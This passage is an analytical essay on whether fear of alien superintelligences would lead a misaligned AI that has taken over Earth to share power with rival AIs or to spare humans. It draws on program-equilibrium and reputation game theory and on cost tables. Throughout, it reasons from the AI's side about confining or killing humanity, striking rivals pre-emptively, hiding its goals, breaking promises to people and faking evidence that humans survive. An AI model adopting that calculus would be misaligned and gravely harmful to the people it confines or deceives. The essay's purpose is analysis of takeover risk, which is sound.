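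He has our descendants in mind, but an AI could face the same choice. An AI that trusts its copies to keep its goals can send them out freely. Otherwise, every colony is a potential rival, and guarding against them will slow its expansion. The prospect of aliens would then give a patient AI a reason to tolerate some loss of control, which is the opposite of what the appeal to unity suggests.

### How much can the weaker side keep?

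How much division matters depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. Luke Perrin, another commenter on Slate Star Codex, imagined two civilisations negotiating when they meet, with the weaker one threatening to destroy whatever the stronger one values. He described three cases.

If attack is easy, the weaker side might be able to ruin its own star systems and 99 per cent of the other side's. Either side could then ruin both, and Perrin expected them to get roughly equal shares. If attack is hard, the weaker side can destroy only its own territory, and the stronger side can probably extort some of it. If nobody can destroy resources quickly, the weaker side can only enjoy what it has until the stronger side takes it.

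As a rough illustration, suppose the weaker side starts with 40 of 100 galaxies and the two sides share equally whatever a deal saves from destruction.

| What the weaker side can destroy | If talks fail, weaker and stronger side are left with | Weaker side's galaxies after a deal |
|---|---|---|
| Its own galaxies and 99 per cent of the other side's | 0 and 0.6 | Almost 50 |
| Only its own galaxies | 0 and 60 | 20 |
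| Nothing | Almost 0 and almost 100 | Almost none |

Sandberg's view of claimed territory suggests an objection to the middle row. He treats such territory as safe because the defender can burn it, so an invader would spend resources on the attack and gain nothing. If so, the stronger side's threat to invade is a bluff, and the weaker side keeps all 40. Perrin's extortion works only if the stronger side would attack at a loss, for instance to make its next threat believable. Sandberg seems right about an aggressor that wants only resources from this one encounter.

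Other readers suggested ways for the weaker side to do better. One proposed constantly firing fast projectiles at the stronger side. If shooting them down took enough energy, the stronger side might prefer to hand over some territory. Another answered that large laser installations could destroy ordinary rockets long before they arrived, but conceded that projectiles at close to light speed would be much harder to stop. Others thought a late-starting AI should hide until it had caught up.

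*Colder Wars*, an essay on Gwern.net, argues that deterrence fails in space and that pre-emptive strikes are almost certain. A commenter cited it in support of Perrin's first case, but it doesn't quite fit because Perrin's equal split requires each side to survive long enough to hit back. If the first strike is decisive, the weaker side can't threaten to retaliate, and even a stronger side that hesitates may lose everything. An AI that believed this would be very harsh towards a possible rival on Earth, and might also worry that free humans would give away its position.

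Naudé reaches a similar conclusion from the "dark forest" hypothesis, the idea that civilisations stay silent because any that reveal themselves are likely to be attacked. In his game, an alien that detects Earth can reply, keep quiet or strike. Striking is the best choice because it removes a possible future threat and has no downside. But the game leaves out retaliation, gains from trade and witnesses, so its assumptions largely determine the result. Janne Korhonen argued in 2013 that even vastly superior aliens would be very unlikely to attack, partly because neighbouring civilisations might see the aggression and join the war. Naudé also allows that superintelligences may prefer to collaborate or avoid one another.

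Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a more detailed argument that the defender has the advantage, from the AI researcher Beren Millidge's analysis of a war between neighbouring galaxies 2.5 million light years apart. In the scenario, both sides have reached the limits of technology, and nothing goes beyond known physics.

Lasers would arrive without warning and could blow the Earth apart in about a thousandth of a second, but the attacker would be aiming with information five million years out of date. Lasers could hit stars and planets, but not habitats that kept changing course at random. Projectiles could steer towards such habitats, but at 90 per cent of light speed they would give the defender up to 250,000 years of warning, and the defender would only have to nudge them off course. An invasion fleet would have to brake, and its exhaust would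 be visible for thousands of years. The attacker would almost certainly use more resources than it could gain, so even an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would end up with fewer of them by invading its neighbours than by staying at home.

If this is right, dividing galaxies between two AIs would do little to weaken their defence against aliens, because each galaxy could defend itself. But the defender's advantage depends on distance. Two AIs in the same solar system would see each other's positions with a delay of only minutes or hours, and most of their early industry would sit on planets with predictable orbits. An Earth-born rival would therefore be easy to reach at a time when a single attack could destroy either side. Once it held galaxies of its own, it would be about as hard to dislodge as an alien. The first AI would therefore have good reason to act early against a rival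 at home, even if the defender's advantage made aliens less threatening.

### Would fear of aliens make humans useful?

A 2026 post on LessWrong argues, to the contrary, that the threat of hostile aliens gives an AI two reasons to want humans as allies. The first is that biological and artificial minds have complementary strengths. Many civilisations may end up with similar AIs, but each has its own accidents of evolution, so a mixed alliance could be harder for an enemy to predict. The second is that a long history of coexistence proves trustworthiness. The post compares this to a blockchain, a shared digital record in which users trust the longest chain of entries. Newly arrived aliens could not quickly produce such a history, and an AI that killed or enslaved humanity would have to start again from nothing.

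The claim about military value is weak. An AI can make itself unpredictable without a biological ally by choosing at random among good strategies. Human minds may contain useful oddities, but the AI would have hundreds of millions of years to study and copy them before it met aliens. The post suggests comparing AI with the intelligence of the whole biosphere, or with greatly enhanced humans, rather than with one ordinary brain. Such an ally would be stronger, but also more capable of building a rival. At best, the argument gives the AI a reason to preserve some humans or detailed records of them, which would take few resources, but not a reason to let humans become powerful.

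The blockchain comparison fails for a different reason. A long chain is hard to fake because an attacker would have to redo the computing work behind it. A powerful AI can live alongside powerless humans for a billion years with almost no effort, and the humans never get a chance to betray it. Their shared history would show that the guards worked, but it would be little evidence of how either side would behave once it could gain from betrayal. According to the post, slave-like control would reset the chain, so the trust it describes requires humans with real freedom and power, whom the AI has most reason to fear.

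The post adds that cooperation is the dominant strategy even if hostile aliens are unlikely, because an AI cannot undo a betrayal. But irreversibility does not show that cooperation does best whatever the other side does, which is what "dominant" means. An AI cannot bring back a species it has destroyed without keeping records, which is some reason to confine people rather than kill them. But cooperation may be just as irreversible, if the AI cannot take back galaxies it has given to a rival.

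## If an AI must learn to bargain with aliens, why not bargain with rivals on Earth too?

An AI from Earth could not stop alien superintelligences from arising at its future borders, and if distance protects defenders as well as Millidge thinks, it would gain little by attacking them. It would probably want to make deals with them instead. No court could enforce those deals, so each side would need ways to check what the other will do and to bind itself to do its part. We can call these methods bargaining machinery.

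The machinery for bargaining with another superintelligence may be hard to develop but easy to reuse. If so, an AI that has to develop it for aliens anyway could also use it with a rival from Earth with little extra effort, and would have less reason to stop that rival from arising. The strength of this argument depends on how the machinery works and how much of the burden of sharing with a rival comes from the machinery.

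### Programs that read each other

Game theorists use the prisoner's dilemma to study the simplest version of the problem. Suppose two AIs, A and B, share a border. Each must decide once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to disarm or attack. The table gives A's payoff first.

| | B disarms | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A disarms** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A attacks** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gets one more point by attacking, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both attack and get 1 each, although both would prefer 3.

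In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) changed the game by letting each player submit a program that can read the other player's program before it chooses. Consider the program "if the other program is identical to this one, disarm; otherwise attack". If both players submit it, the texts match and each gets 3. If B submits anything else, A's program attacks and B gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so two selfish players disarm in a game they play only once. Tennenholtz also proved that such programs can support any achievable outcome in which every player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could force on it.

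The trick is fragile, though. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that someone from another community might write a slightly different version of the program, and the two versions would then attack each other. An AI from Earth and an AI from another galaxy would be very unlikely to write identical programs.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaced the comparison of texts with a search for a proof. Its program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each must first prove that the other will. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove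 the statement itself. Here the statement is "both FairBots cooperate". If a proof of it existed, each FairBot would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The system can verify that reasoning, so it can prove that both cooperate. Each FairBot then finds this proof and cooperates. The result holds even if the FairBots were written in different programming languages.

Proofs may be the wrong tool for minds like today's AIs because, as Cooper and colleagues note, it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. They instead work with programs that simulate each other. The simplest such program disarms with a small probability, say 5 per cent, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the simulated move. When two of these programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, but every level has a 5 per cent chance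 of ending the chain, so it stops after 19 simulations on average. An opponent that always attacks would gain whenever the program disarmed at random, but it would still average only 1.15 points instead of 3.

This method fails with three players because, if A's simulation shows B attacking, A cannot tell whether B is cheating or punishing C for cheating. Cooper and colleagues fix this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which lets them keep their simulations synchronised. A deal among several civilisations might need this fix, though a deal between two AIs on Earth would not.

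An AI may also know only part of how its opponent works. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, gave each program a belief about which program it was facing instead of its opponent's code. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, greater transparency increased both the amount of cooperation that could last in equilibrium and the amount that emerged as programs that scored better became more common. They also describe a variant of FairBot that looks only for proofs up to a fixed length and still cooperates with itself if the limit is high enough.

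### Making a real mind readable

Barasz and colleagues call their set-up artificial because it assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of source code and perhaps impossibly long computations. They think it shows that this kind of cooperation is possible, but not that it is practical. A superintelligence that grew out of a neural network would probably have to redesign itself before anyone could verify much about it.

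Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, explain why an AI might change its utility function, the formal statement of what it values, to gain others' trust. In their example, an AI that wants only paperclips needs the trust of people who could switch it off. It changes its goals to give weight to what those people want, because it expects to end up with more paperclips that way, and then rewrites its code so that they can see the change. Miller and colleagues think many AIs might converge on goals that others can easily verify. AIs that wanted to keep their other secrets could let an agreed program examine their code and report only their goals.

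An AI that quickly became the most powerful agent anywhere would have little reason to do any of this, since it would not need anyone's trust. But Miller and colleagues add that an AI that dominated the solar system might work out that it would eventually meet alien peers. That expectation could give it a reason it would otherwise lack to develop ways of earning trust.

Being readable also has drawbacks. In another of the paper's examples, an AI has to defend a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid just the surrounding fields if they can't tell. If everyone knows that the AI can lie, attackers ignore its claims and raid the fields every time. An AI that cannot lie will announce that its castle is strong whenever that is true, so attackers can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. It then loses the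 castle half the time, which an AI might well consider worse than having its fields raided every time.

The other side also has to rule out tricks. An AI could sincerely change its goals after hiding a virus near its code that would later change them back. Miller and colleagues expect AIs to spend resources searching themselves for such traps, and they think the fear of a reversion will reduce the trust an AI can gain by changing its goals. An AI could also hand over an honest program and run a different one. Two AIs on Earth might guard against this by jointly inspecting each other's data centres. A civilisation spread across thousands of galaxies could show its neighbours one mind at the border and keep another at home, although Miller and colleagues suspect that an AI with its code in so many places would find it harder to hide its goals. Either way, an AI could not simply reuse a method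 that had worked on Earth when it bargained at the border.

Soares and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggest how two superintelligences could make a deal without relying on each other's existing minds. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine the two AIs jointly supervising the construction of a third that both trust. The two AIs then hand it power in small portions until it can carry out the deal by itself. If one side stops, the other can stop too, having lost little.

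The third AI could also carry out a values handshake, with each side's goals weighted by, for example, its chance of winning a war. In *The Hour I First Believed*, Scott Alexander points out an advantage over dividing territory. If a paperclip AI from Earth merged with a thumbtack AI from the Andromeda galaxy, their successor could use each resource for whichever product it suited better, without having to trade.

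Merging goals with a rival on Earth could backfire when an AI later meets aliens, however. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip AI and a thumbtack AI that have merged their goals half and half. They then meet a powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. Giving in may serve their merged goals, because the three of them could make so many thumbtacks together. If they do, the AI that originally wanted only paperclips ends up helping to rid the universe of them. It could have protected itself by refusing, from the start, any future change that would be a loss by the standard of its original goals. But a partner who saw that restriction would trust it less. An AI that merges with a rival on Earth therefore has to consider how the merged goals will fare in every later negotiation.

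Binding commitments can even cause conflict. An AI that rewrote itself so that it could not bear to accept less than 80 per cent of a disputed sum could expect an ordinary partner to give in. But two AIs that had done this would get nothing. Barasz and colleagues leave open how programs like FairBot should settle disputes over shares.

### Why a growing rival invites attack

Political scientists often treat war as a failure of bargaining, since fighting destroys things that the two sides could have divided. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies their standard model to humans and AIs of roughly human ability. Suppose that A would win a war with probability *w*, and that the war would destroy a fraction *d* of whatever the two sides are fighting over. A can expect *w*(1 − *d*) from fighting, and B can expect (1 − *w*)(1 − *d*). Both sides therefore prefer peace if A's share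 lies between

*w*(1 − *d*) and 1 − (1 − *w*)(1 − *d*).

With even odds and 20 per cent destruction, that means any share between 40 and 60 per cent. The range is always exactly *d* wide, because the two sides' combined gain from a peace deal is whatever the war would have destroyed.

Goldstein concentrates on two reasons wars happen anyway. The sides may disagree about who would win, or they may not trust each other to keep the bargain. Alexander expects two superintelligences to predict the outcome of a war so well that fighting it would be redundant, which would settle the disagreement about who would win. However, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) argues that very capable AIs might still end up in conflicts that leave all of them worse off than some alternative. This seems right as long as the AIs can hide weapons and plans from each other. Reading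 each other's minds, if it works, would make that harder.

Trust is harder to establish when one side is growing stronger. In the earlier example of a war with a new Earth-born rival, the first AI has a 5 per cent chance of defeat and expects to keep about 90 per cent of everything, while the rival can expect just under 5 per cent. Both would do better with a deal that gave the rival 7 per cent and the first AI 93. But suppose the rival will be equally strong in a few years. It could then expect 47.5 per cent from a war, so it would have no reason to stay content with 7. The first AI can foresee that waiting would leave it with at most 52.5 per cent, so it attacks while it is still ahead, although both sides would have preferred the deal.

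For example, Goldstein notes that Israel attacked an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to keep Iraq from developing nuclear weapons, and that some scholars think Germany went to war in 1914 partly to stop Russia from growing stronger. Sudden shifts in power are particularly dangerous. The political scientist James Fearon, whose work Goldstein draws on, argues that rational opponents may keep the peace during a gradual shift by bargaining throughout it. A new superintelligence that rapidly improves itself would leave rivals very little time to bargain.

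The bargaining methods could remove this cause of war. If the first AI could verify, by reading the rival's mind, that the rival would still accept 7 per cent once it was strong enough to demand more, the first AI would no longer need to attack early. The commitment would have to be extremely robust, because some bargains themselves shift power. Goldstein's example is a bargain over an AI's right to improve itself, in which any compromise that lets the AI improve a little also makes it a little more powerful. A rival with 7 per cent of the galaxies would have a secure base and a very long time to look for a way out of its promise.

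But a deal can be better than war for both sides only because war is destructive. Goldstein leaves out AIs that are dramatically stronger than humans, since the model doesn't apply to conflicts as one-sided as people stepping on anthills. A superintelligence that confines a helpless humanity destroys almost nothing by doing so, so the two sides together have almost nothing to gain from bargaining over whether humans may build a rival.

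### What would sharing cost?

We can now test the shared-cost argument by counting everything as a percentage of what the AI could ever own. Let *F* be the cost of developing the machinery, *p* the chance that the AI will need it for aliens anyway, *c* the cost of making one deal with it, and *s* the share that the rival gets. Let *k* be the cost of prevention, *r* the chance that prevention fails, and *L* the loss if it does. The AI would have paid for the machinery with probability *p* in any case, so only (1 − *p*)*F* counts against a deal on Earth. Sharing is better if

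(1 − *p*)*F* + *c* + *s* < *k* + *rL*.

If the AI expects no aliens, *p* is zero and the deal on Earth has to justify all of *F*. Expecting aliens therefore reduces the AI's losses from sharing by at most *pF*. It doesn't change *s*, because the AI loses the galaxies that the rival keeps no matter what else it uses its machinery for.

The table compares two situations. In one, the rival is already running, and the first AI can stop it only by going to war on the terms described above, so *k* is the war damage. In the other, nobody has built the rival yet, and the first AI can prevent it by confining humans. All the numbers are invented, and those for confinement are deliberately pessimistic.

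| | Rival already running | Rival not yet built |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery (*F*) | 4 | 4 |
| One deal (*c*) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Rival's share (*s*) | 7 | 7 |
| War damage or cost of confinement (*k*) | 5 | 0.1 |
| Chance of failure (*r*) | 5% | 1% |
| Loss after failure (*L*) | 95 | 50 |
| **Total cost of stopping the rival** | **9.75** | **0.6** |
| **Total cost of sharing, no aliens expected** | **11.25** | **11.25** |
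| **Total cost of sharing, *p* = 80%** | **8.05** | **8.05** |

If the rival is already running, expecting aliens changes the AI's decision. An AI that expects no aliens would rather fight than spend resources on the machinery, but one with an 80 per cent chance of needing the machinery anyway does better to make the deal. If nobody has built the rival yet, the AI prevents it from being built in either case. Even if aliens were certain, so that the deal required no extra machinery, the AI would lose 7.25 per cent by sharing and 0.6 per cent by preventing the rival.

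In general, the prospect of meeting aliens changes the AI's decision only if sharing would otherwise be worse than stopping the rival by less than *pF*. The gap can be that small when stopping the rival would take a lot of resources or might well fail, and when the rival would settle for little.

A secure AI is probably much further from that point than the table suggests. By Greenblatt's and Christiano's estimates, the resources spent confining humans and the expected loss from a break-out would together come to at most about two billionths of everything the AI could own. If it could eventually own ten million galaxies, giving one to an Earth-born rival would mean giving up 50 times as much. If each additional galaxy is worth less to the AI than the last, losing one would matter less, but the AI would still prefer confinement.

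*F* is hard to estimate. An AI that owns galaxies would hardly notice the computing power, so *F* is probably mostly the risk of rewriting its own mind. If that carried a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the goals it was trying to protect, *F* would be a millionth of everything, or about ten galaxies. The AI might want to spread this risk over many deals, but the benefit of doing so cannot make up for a rival's share that is larger than everything the AI would give up for prevention.

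The argument for bargaining with rivals on Earth looks stronger for an AI that has only just gained power, because its attempts to prevent rivals might easily fail. But such an AI has also had the least time to develop the machinery for bargaining. Letting a competitor read its mind at that stage could reveal exactly how to defeat it.

### Could the machinery wait?

On the estimates of Hanson and colleagues, the AI would not meet a neighbour for roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. It would not need to finish the machinery in its first decade, and could probably build it later with much less effort, since it would have more knowledge and far more resources. If building it later would take an eighth of the effort, building it now saves only that eighth. In the example with the rival already running, the AI would then lose 10.85 per cent by sharing instead of 8.05, and would go back to preferring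 war. This seems to be the most serious problem for the shared-cost argument, since it affects even the cases where the calculation would otherwise favour sharing.

The AI might also need some of the bargaining tools early to manage its own successors and distant colonies. Their goals could drift away from its own, and tools for reading minds would help it keep them aligned. Checking a cooperative copy is easier than checking a stranger that may try to cheat, so these tools would cover only part of what a deal requires. They would make a deal with an Earth-born rival somewhat easier, but they would do so even if there were no aliens. The more of the bargaining tools the AI needs for its own colonies, the less the prospect of meeting aliens affects whether it bargains with rivals on Earth.

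Bargaining with a rival on Earth could also be useful practice, because the AI might never be able to revise its first deal with an alien civilisation. The AI would not have designed the rival, so the rival might think of tricks that the AI had missed. But the AI could also create its own opponents, give them strange goals, keep them confined and run as many trials as it liked over hundreds of millions of years. And a rival trained by humans on much the same data might resemble the first AI more closely than it resembled anything from another galaxy. If the AI had an 80 per cent chance of meeting aliens and gave up 7 per cent of everything to practise with a rival, that practice would have to improve the outcome of the meeting by almost 9 per cent of everything, beyond what practice with opponents it had made could achieve.

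An AI can also consistently treat existing rivals differently from possible ones. Under a peers-only policy, it bargains with agents that are already strong and prevents weak ones from becoming strong. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the two Earth-built AIs are both running before they make their deal, so the alternative for each is war. An AI that rules Earth alone only needs to guard against new rivals if it doesn't make a deal. Aliens might disapprove of this policy, but if they can read the AI's mind directly, they may learn little more from its past conduct.

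### Humans cannot check the promises

Humans could not use most of these methods. Soares and Yudkowsky consider a young AI that people could still shut down. It offers them a good future, including a large fraction of the universe's resources, if they let it grow into a superintelligence. Even if the AI could bind itself, people could not tell whether its commitment would survive its growth. The AI might be lying or mistaken about what it will later do. If people would release it whether or not its commitment would last, it loses nothing by breaking its word once it has grown.

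Soares and Yudkowsky compare making a deal with an AI to buying a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to you, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is $8,000. Buying makes sense only if you think the car is more than 80 per cent likely to work. But a salesman who can see that you know nothing about cars will offer you a broken one, even if he is honest with mechanics. An AI could likewise keep every promise to other superintelligences and none to us. It could offer people tools for reading its mind, but they would have to trust that the tools showed its real thoughts. Any safeguards it helped them build might contain weaknesses that only it could find.

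The theory gives an AI no reason to be lenient. Barasz and colleagues prefer PrudentBot, a program stricter than FairBot. It cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but it exploits a program that cooperates with everyone. Barasz and colleagues defend this by pointing out that nobody with a cold would infect their friends to repay the virus for not mutating into something worse. People who trusted an AI they could not read would be in much the same position as the virus, and the AI would have little reason to repay their trust.

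People may not need a proof. Duclaux and colleagues found that cooperation increases with transparency, so partial knowledge of how an AI works might support a partial deal. That might help people who can still decide whether to release the AI, provided their decision actually depends on what it would later do. Once it has taken over, they have little left to withhold. It mainly wants them not to build another AI, and it can use guards to prevent that without trusting anyone's promise.

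Sparing humans therefore requires none of these bargaining tools. The AI can confine people without reading their minds or letting them read its own, so needing the tools for aliens gives it no reason to keep people alive. People could benefit from the tools indirectly if they had built a second superintelligence that cared about them, because it could check the first AI's promises and use part of its share of any bargain to help them. But they would have to get it running before the first AI stopped them.

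## Would alien AIs know or care how an AI had treated its rivals?

People often judge strangers by their past because they can't read their minds, and alien superintelligences might do the same. If they preferred to deal with AIs that had shown restraint at home, an AI from Earth that killed humans or crushed a rival in its first years of power might be worse off for it hundreds of millions of years later. Game theorists have worked out when a selfish agent should care about its reputation, mostly by studying a game about shops.

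### The chain-store game

A chain has the only shop in each of many towns. In one town after another, a local firm decides whether to open a competing shop. If it does, the chain can share the market or start a price war that hurts them both. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) uses the payoffs below, where *a* is more than 1 and *b* is between 0 and 1.

| | Local firm gets | Chain gets |
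|---|---|---|
| Firm stays out | 0 | *a* |
| Firm enters, chain shares | *b* | 0 |
| Firm enters, chain fights | *b* − 1 | −1 |

The game theorist Reinhard Selten showed that if everyone knows the payoffs, the chain can't scare off later firms by fighting the first few. In the last town there is nobody left to scare, so the chain shares. Since it will share there whatever happens earlier, it gains nothing by fighting in the second-last town. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so the chain never fights. The firms don't need to look at its past, because they can work out what it will do.

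Kreps and Wilson add the assumption that the local firms see a slight chance that the chain is "strong", meaning it benefits from price wars. A strong chain always fights, so a chain that shares even once reveals that it is weak, and every later firm enters.

Suppose *b* is one half. A firm will then enter only if it thinks the chain is at least 50 per cent likely to share. If the chain fights anyway, the other firms must at least double their estimate of the chance that it is strong. Starting from one in a thousand, ten doublings would take that estimate past 100 per cent, so no more than ten firms can find it worthwhile to enter. With more than ten towns left, even a weak chain would certainly fight, so the firms stay out. In a game with a hundred towns, an initial estimate of one in a thousand is enough to keep firms out of about ninety of them.

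Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reach a similar result by assuming instead that firms suspect the chain of following a fixed rule, such as always fighting. Suppose every firm could earn at least three quarters as much elsewhere as by sharing a market. If the firms put even a one-in-a-billion chance on the chain having a rule of always fighting, at most fourteen of them will ever challenge a chain that always fights, however many towns there are.

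Milgrom and Roberts expect reputations to form wherever people are unsure of one another's options or motives and can see how others behaved in similar situations. They also find that a reputation is worth more if its owner can use it often and soon. By both measures, a reputation would be worth little to an AI from Earth, which might border only a dozen or so other civilisations and would probably meet none of them for at least 200 million years.

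Patience can make up for the delay. In Kreps and Wilson's game, a weak chain gives in at once if it values the next period at less than 1/(*a* + 1) of the present one. Suppose the AI from the earlier example, which values each year a hundred-millionth less than the one before, must wait 500 million years to use its reputation. By this rule, it would protect its reputation only if the later gain were at least about 150 times the immediate loss. Sparing humans could easily meet that condition, but giving away galaxies hardly ever would.

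### Which reputation would pay?

Both papers are about a reputation for aggression. They explain that a monopolist might start a price war that loses it money in order to frighten other firms. An AI might likewise want aliens to believe that it fights every challenger, and might see a rival on Earth as a chance to prove it. Milgrom and Roberts also let their firms suspect that the monopolist always shares the market, but the only effect is that some firm tests the monopolist early on. By the same logic, aliens might probe the borders of an AI they thought was gentle.

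Killing humans would be poor evidence of toughness, though. Price wars impress the other firms because the chain loses money in them. A secure AI would lose almost nothing by killing people who can't fight back, so aliens would learn little about whether it would accept heavy losses to defend a galaxy. They would learn more from a war against a rival AI that was already running.

Toughness can also backfire when both sides want a reputation for it. In another version of Kreps and Wilson's game, one chain faces the same firm repeatedly, and each is unsure whether the other benefits from fighting. This leads to a game of chicken, in which each side keeps fighting a little longer in the hope that the other will give in, even if it was almost certain from the start that both would lose money for a while. Two AIs that share a border, each wanting to look tough to its other neighbours, could end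 up in a similar war.

Kreps and Wilson suspect that a theorist could produce almost any behaviour in a long game by choosing the right initial doubt, and they note that game theory does not determine which doubt to choose. An ordinary AI would gain by imitating gentle AIs if aliens think that some AIs are gentle by nature and make good partners, but by imitating ruthless ones if aliens think that some are ruthless and best left alone. Anyone who argues that an AI would show restraint for the sake of its reputation therefore has to explain why aliens would be looking for restraint.

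### The case for preserving progenitors

The fullest explanation comes from a post on LessWrong, which argues that even a misaligned AI might preserve its progenitors, the biological species that built it. The AI doesn't know whether aliens exist, where they are or how they reason, but it knows it couldn't undo killing humanity. Aliens who found out might conclude that it was a ruthless maximiser that couldn't plan for the long term or live alongside anyone else. They might retaliate, or exclude it from alliances and agreements to share resources. Some alien AIs might also be aligned with their own makers and want to punish an AI that had destroyed its own. Since keeping humans alive takes so few resources, the AI could do it as a precaution. This could make sense even if there were no aliens, as long as the AI couldn't rule them out.

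If many AIs reasoned like this, it would become normal for them to spare their makers, and an AI that had killed its makers would stand out. People might try to encourage this norm, for instance by asking aliens to treat an AI better if it has treated its creators well, as *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* proposes.

An AI that is unsure whether aliens prefer restraint or ruthlessness can keep people confined for 200 million years while it tries to find out. It can still kill them if ruthlessness turns out to be advantageous, or release them and even let them build a rival AI if aliens turn out to care how it treats them.

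According to the LessWrong argument, humans might get a reprieve, but only a conditional and perhaps temporary one. Preservation could mean anything from a flourishing society to people barely kept alive, and on some moral views, a very long, joyless confinement would be worse than a quick death. If aliens cared how the captives lived, the AI could improve people's lives using very few of its resources.

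### Putting numbers on restraint

Let *q* be the chance that the AI meets aliens who learn what it did at home. Let *d* be the chance that such aliens reward restraint, and *g* the AI's gain if they do. Let *e* be the chance that they reward ruthlessness, and *h* the gain from that. If restraint costs the AI *C*, then it pays when

*q*(*dg* − *eh*) > *C*.

We can again measure gains and losses as shares of everything the AI could ever own. If *q* is one in a thousand, *d* is 1 per cent, *e* is half a per cent, and either reward would be worth 1 per cent of everything, the left-hand side is 50 billionths. If we much more generously assume that *q* and *d* are both one half, *e* is one tenth, and either reward would be worth 10 per cent, the left-hand side is 2 per cent.

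The table compares both estimates with several kinds of restraint. Each row lists what the AI loses compared with its harsher alternative. The loss for the deal with a running rival comes from the earlier example in which the AI can delay developing most of its bargaining machinery.

| Kind of restraint | Cost to the AI | Pays on the cautious estimate? | Pays on the generous estimate? |
|---|---|---|---|
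| Confine humans instead of killing them | About 2 billionths | Yes | Yes |
| Give a new rival one galaxy out of ten million | 100 billionths | No | Yes |
| Make a deal with a running rival instead of fighting it | 1.1 per cent | No | Yes |
| Let humans build a rival that takes 7 per cent | About 10 per cent | No | No |
| Let humans build a rival that takes a quarter | About 25 per cent | No | No |

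The numbers are invented, but the gap between the top and bottom rows is so wide that other reasonable numbers would give much the same pattern. Even if aliens were certain to find out, to reward restraint and not to reward ruthlessness, the AI would give a rival a quarter of everything only if the aliens' goodwill were worth more than that. It's hard to see where that much value would come from. The aliens could hand over their own galaxies, which seems unlikely, or they could refrain from seizing the AI's. But if defence in space is as strong as Millidge's analysis suggests, they couldn't seize that much anyway.

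Reputation is more likely to matter when a rival AI is already running. War and a deal may then be almost equally good for the AI, so a small reputational benefit from making peace could lead it to choose the deal. Aliens would also be particularly interested in how the AI had treated such a rival, because the rival could have hurt it.

Sparing humans takes so few resources that the decision depends on whether *dg* is larger than *eh* much more than on the size of the probabilities. If aliens are more inclined to reward ruthlessness, the left-hand side is negative, and an AI that cares only about its reputation would kill people however little it took to keep them alive. If aliens lean even slightly the other way, a modest chance of meeting them is enough to make sparing humans worthwhile.

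Aliens might also not care at all. According to the LessWrong argument, people could matter to negotiating superintelligences about as much as honey bees have mattered to people. Australia has objected to Japanese whaling for decades, yet the two countries remain close trading partners. If aliens felt about humans as Australians feel about whales, *d* might be fairly high but *g* would be small. On the cautious estimate, *g* and *h* could shrink from 1 per cent of everything to about 0.04 per cent before sparing humans stopped being worthwhile. Even that is about 4,000 galaxies out of ten million, so indifferent aliens would give the AI little reason to keep people alive unless it was much more confident of meeting them.

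### What could aliens check?

A firm in the chain-store game sees every earlier price war, but aliens would have a much poorer view of Earth. They could still, in principle, watch an AI's takeover before meeting it. Suppose two civilisations start a billion light years apart and each expands at half the speed of light. If we ignore the expansion of the universe, light from the takeover reaches the advancing aliens after about 670 million years, roughly 330 million years before the borders meet.

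To see the Earth as more than a point at that distance, aliens would need linked telescopes spanning about twice the distance from the Earth to the sun. A mature civilisation could surely build that, and might then see whether the AI had stripped the planet or frozen it by surrounding the sun with collectors. To see anything as small as a person, the telescopes would have to span about 400 light years. The light from any given year also takes only a year to pass, so the aliens would have to be recording the Earth before they knew it mattered. They could probably learn whether the AI had wrecked the planet, but they would struggle to tell whether anyone still lived there, let alone how well they were living.

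After the borders met, the aliens could send a probe to inspect Earth. At 90 per cent of light speed, it would take more than 550 million years to get there, and its report would take another 500 million to come back. No alien civilisation could wait that long before making its first deal, so it would have to rely on what it could examine at the border, and the AI would choose what to put there. The AI might settle a few million contented humans nearby and keep none anywhere else. It might also have killed everyone long ago, kept their genomes, and made new people shortly before the aliens arrived.

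Such forgery is the most serious problem for the LessWrong argument, and its proponent admits to having no strong answer. If faking is easy, the AI could kill people and fake evidence that it had spared them, and aliens who expected this wouldn't bother to ask for evidence. One possible reply is that an AI that had kept its makers alive would want to make this as easy to check as possible, by inviting observers or leaving durable records. It could broadcast those records from the beginning, so that aliens received them in order over millions of years and could tell if it later changed its story, though this wouldn't show that the original story was true.

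A better reply is that killing people and faking their survival would save the AI only about two billionths of everything, while risking its reward if the aliens saw through the trick. Keeping real humans is the better choice if the chance of exposure is above about 2 per cent on the cautious estimate, or one in 12 million on the generous one. The AI would be trying to fool minds at least as capable as its own, so it could hardly be confident of escaping detection. Aliens could follow the same reasoning and infer that an AI with living humans to show them had probably kept them all along.

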